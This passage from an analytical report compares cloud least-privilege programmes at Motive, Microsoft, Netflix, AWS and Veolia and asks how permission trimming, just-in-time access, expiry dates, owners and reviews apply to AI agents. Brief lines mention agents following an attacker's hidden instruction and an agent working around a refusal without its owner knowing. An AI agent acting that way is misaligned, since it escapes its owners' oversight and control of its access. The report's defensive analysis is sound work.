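Motive's automatic process removes a permission if its score is below 0.1. If two of a role's 20 members use a permission every other day, its score is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, so the process would remove it even though both people rely on it for their work.

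Moolrajani addresses this problem by splitting the role. Motive had 29 people in one administrator role with 75 permissions. It created smaller roles for particular teams, such as one for database administrators with 18 permissions, and the average number of permissions per person fell to 32. This reduces each person's access even if the company as a whole still uses the same permissions.

Motive generates new policies every week, so the reduction may well have lasted, but Moolrajani gives no later count. He also doesn't report how many people lost access they needed. The roles belonged to employees rather than AI agents, so anyone affected could complain.

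| Programme | Whose access | Reported reduction | Evidence that it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, in Kannan | Microsoft's own applications | Over 1,000 scenarios, starting total unknown | Monitoring, but no figures |
| Unused applications, in Microsoft | Applications in Microsoft's tenants | 1.4 million deleted, starting total unknown | None reported |
| Repokid, in Farrow | Netflix's applications | No figures | Runs continuously, but no figures |
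| AWS experiment, in D’Antoni and colleagues | 11 roles | 76% of allowed actions on average | Tested on logs only |
| Veolia, in Yadav and Zhang | Over 1,000 user and service accounts | 1.2 million permissions, starting total unknown | One-time clean-up |
| Motive, in Moolrajani | One role for employees | 763 permissions to 286 | Weekly updates, but no later count |

None of these programmes had a comparison group of similar accounts that the company left alone. The lack of one matters less here than it did for Google's warnings to app developers, because developers often removed permissions without being warned. Roles in a company's cloud rarely shrink by themselves, so the programmes probably caused most of the reductions. A comparison group would still be needed to find out whether the programmes led to fewer breaches, or how much work they disrupted.

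### Trimming an agent's permissions

None of the programmes reported a result for AI agents. Automatic trimming should work on an agent that has its own role and does much the same thing every week. It would also remove the permissions of an agent left over from a pilot project, even if no one remembered the agent.

Removing permissions that go unused for 90 days would do less for an agent with varied work, which may use most of its permissions at some point in that period and so keep them all the time. The log is also a poorer guide to what an agent needs, because the agent may have used a stronger tool than necessary, as many did in Yang and colleagues' experiment. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that their logs contain no malicious requests, which would be false if an agent had followed an attacker's hidden instruction.

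Restoring permissions after a mistake could also be harder for agents. Netflix could restore an application's permissions with a button once it knew the application had broken, but if an agent works around a refusal, its owner might never hear about it.

Trimming also has to start with excess access, because unused permissions can only be identified after a period of use. Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *IAM Policy Autopilot*, point out that developers who start with broad access often put off narrowing it indefinitely. Their program, also from AWS, reads an application's code before launch and works out which permissions its calls to AWS require. The resulting policies allowed about a tenth as many permissions as the best selection of AWS's ready-made policies. They were enough to run 9 of 10 small test applications and 11 of the 12 parts of a larger chatbot.

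The program could help a coding agent write a policy for an application the agent has just built, and it includes a tool server that coding assistants can call, but Filieri and colleagues leave testing this use to later work. The program could not produce a narrow policy for an agent that decides which calls to make while it runs.

### Just-in-time access and expiry dates

With just-in-time access, every permission ends automatically, so no one has to predict which permissions will go unused. By September 2024 Microsoft had built a system that finds permanent access to its production systems and either removes it or asks someone to investigate. The company had also ended permanent administrator access for two groups who manage its software development platform. A year later it reported that permanent administrator access had fallen, without saying by how much, and that administrators had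 to request higher privileges when they needed them.

A company with request records could easily calculate the reduction in total hours of access for its staff and its agents. Suppose ten administrators each hold a powerful permission all week, for a total of 1,680 hours. If each instead requests it five times a week for two hours at a time, the total falls by 94%, to 100 hours.

An agent that works day and night might show a much smaller reduction. If it requests write access every few minutes and a program approves every request, it will hold the permission almost continuously. Cloud Security Alliance's *The DevOps Guide to Applying the Principle of Least Privilege in AWS* recommends just-in-time access for software as well as people, but this is advice, not a test result.

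Microsoft also put expiry dates on some credentials. It limited personal access tokens, the kind of credential in the GitHub example, to seven days. A token left in a forgotten file now stops working within a week, but employees have to replace the tokens they still use every week, and the new ones may be just as broad. Test tenants now have a fixed lifetime too. Microsoft doesn't report how many tokens or tenants expired, or how many people renewed them. The renewal rate would be especially useful to know, because if people renew everything automatically, expiry dates remove only forgotten access. That would still be worthwhile, since most leftover access is forgotten.

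### Named owners and access reviews

When an agent has a named owner, the company knows whom to ask whether the agent still needs its access. As part of an effort to record who owns what, Microsoft had entered 23,000 applications into its emergency response system by September 2024. It later reported that it records about 80% of its code repositories and build pipelines when someone creates them and the rest within 24 hours. These figures measure how complete the records are, not whether applications with owners lose unneeded permissions sooner. Microsoft could check that by comparing them with applications that have no owner.

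Microsoft describes only one of these measures specifically for AI agents, and it is a product feature. Grebnov writes that Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's identity system for agents, can tie each agent to a human sponsor who is accountable for it, but he reports no results from it. A sponsor's name would help someone investigating an incident, but having a sponsor who is responsible for 40 agents and has no time to look at them is not much better than having no owner.

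Microsoft introduced access reviews every 180 days for its development platform, but it too did not report how much access the reviews removed. The best available figure still comes from the investment bank in the field studies, where employees gave up 15% of the applications they could reach. However, these were people reviewing their own access, and nobody reported whether they later regained the access they gave up.

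In its 2026 update, Microsoft concludes that security controls last only when a company checks them continuously instead of auditing them periodically. McPeak had made a similar argument at Netflix, where manual reviews took up the security team's time and still missed applications that had changed. Both had built automated systems, and neither compared continuous checks with periodic reviews on similar accounts. A company could also combine the two, as Yadav and Zhang suggest, by sending Google's recommendations to the managers who carry out quarterly reviews. The managers would then see which permissions an account had not used, information the reviewers at the bank lacked. But a manager who approves by routine could approve the recommendations just as quickly.

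### Official guidance

Governments have published advice on agents' access, but not evidence of what happens when companies follow it. The guide by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners uses hypothetical companies as examples, and NIST has not finished its advice on agents' identity and authorization.

Older official advice has at least led to progress reports. Microsoft compares its programme with NIST's general cybersecurity framework and with the Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendations. In September 2024 it marked two of the Board's three recommendations on its security culture as complete. This is Microsoft's own assessment of whether it followed them, and it doesn't measure how much access its software lost. The Board may have contributed to the large clean-up that followed, since Nadella made security the top priority two months after its recommendations. But Microsoft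 had launched the programme four months before the recommendations, in response to attacks it would have had to deal with anyway.
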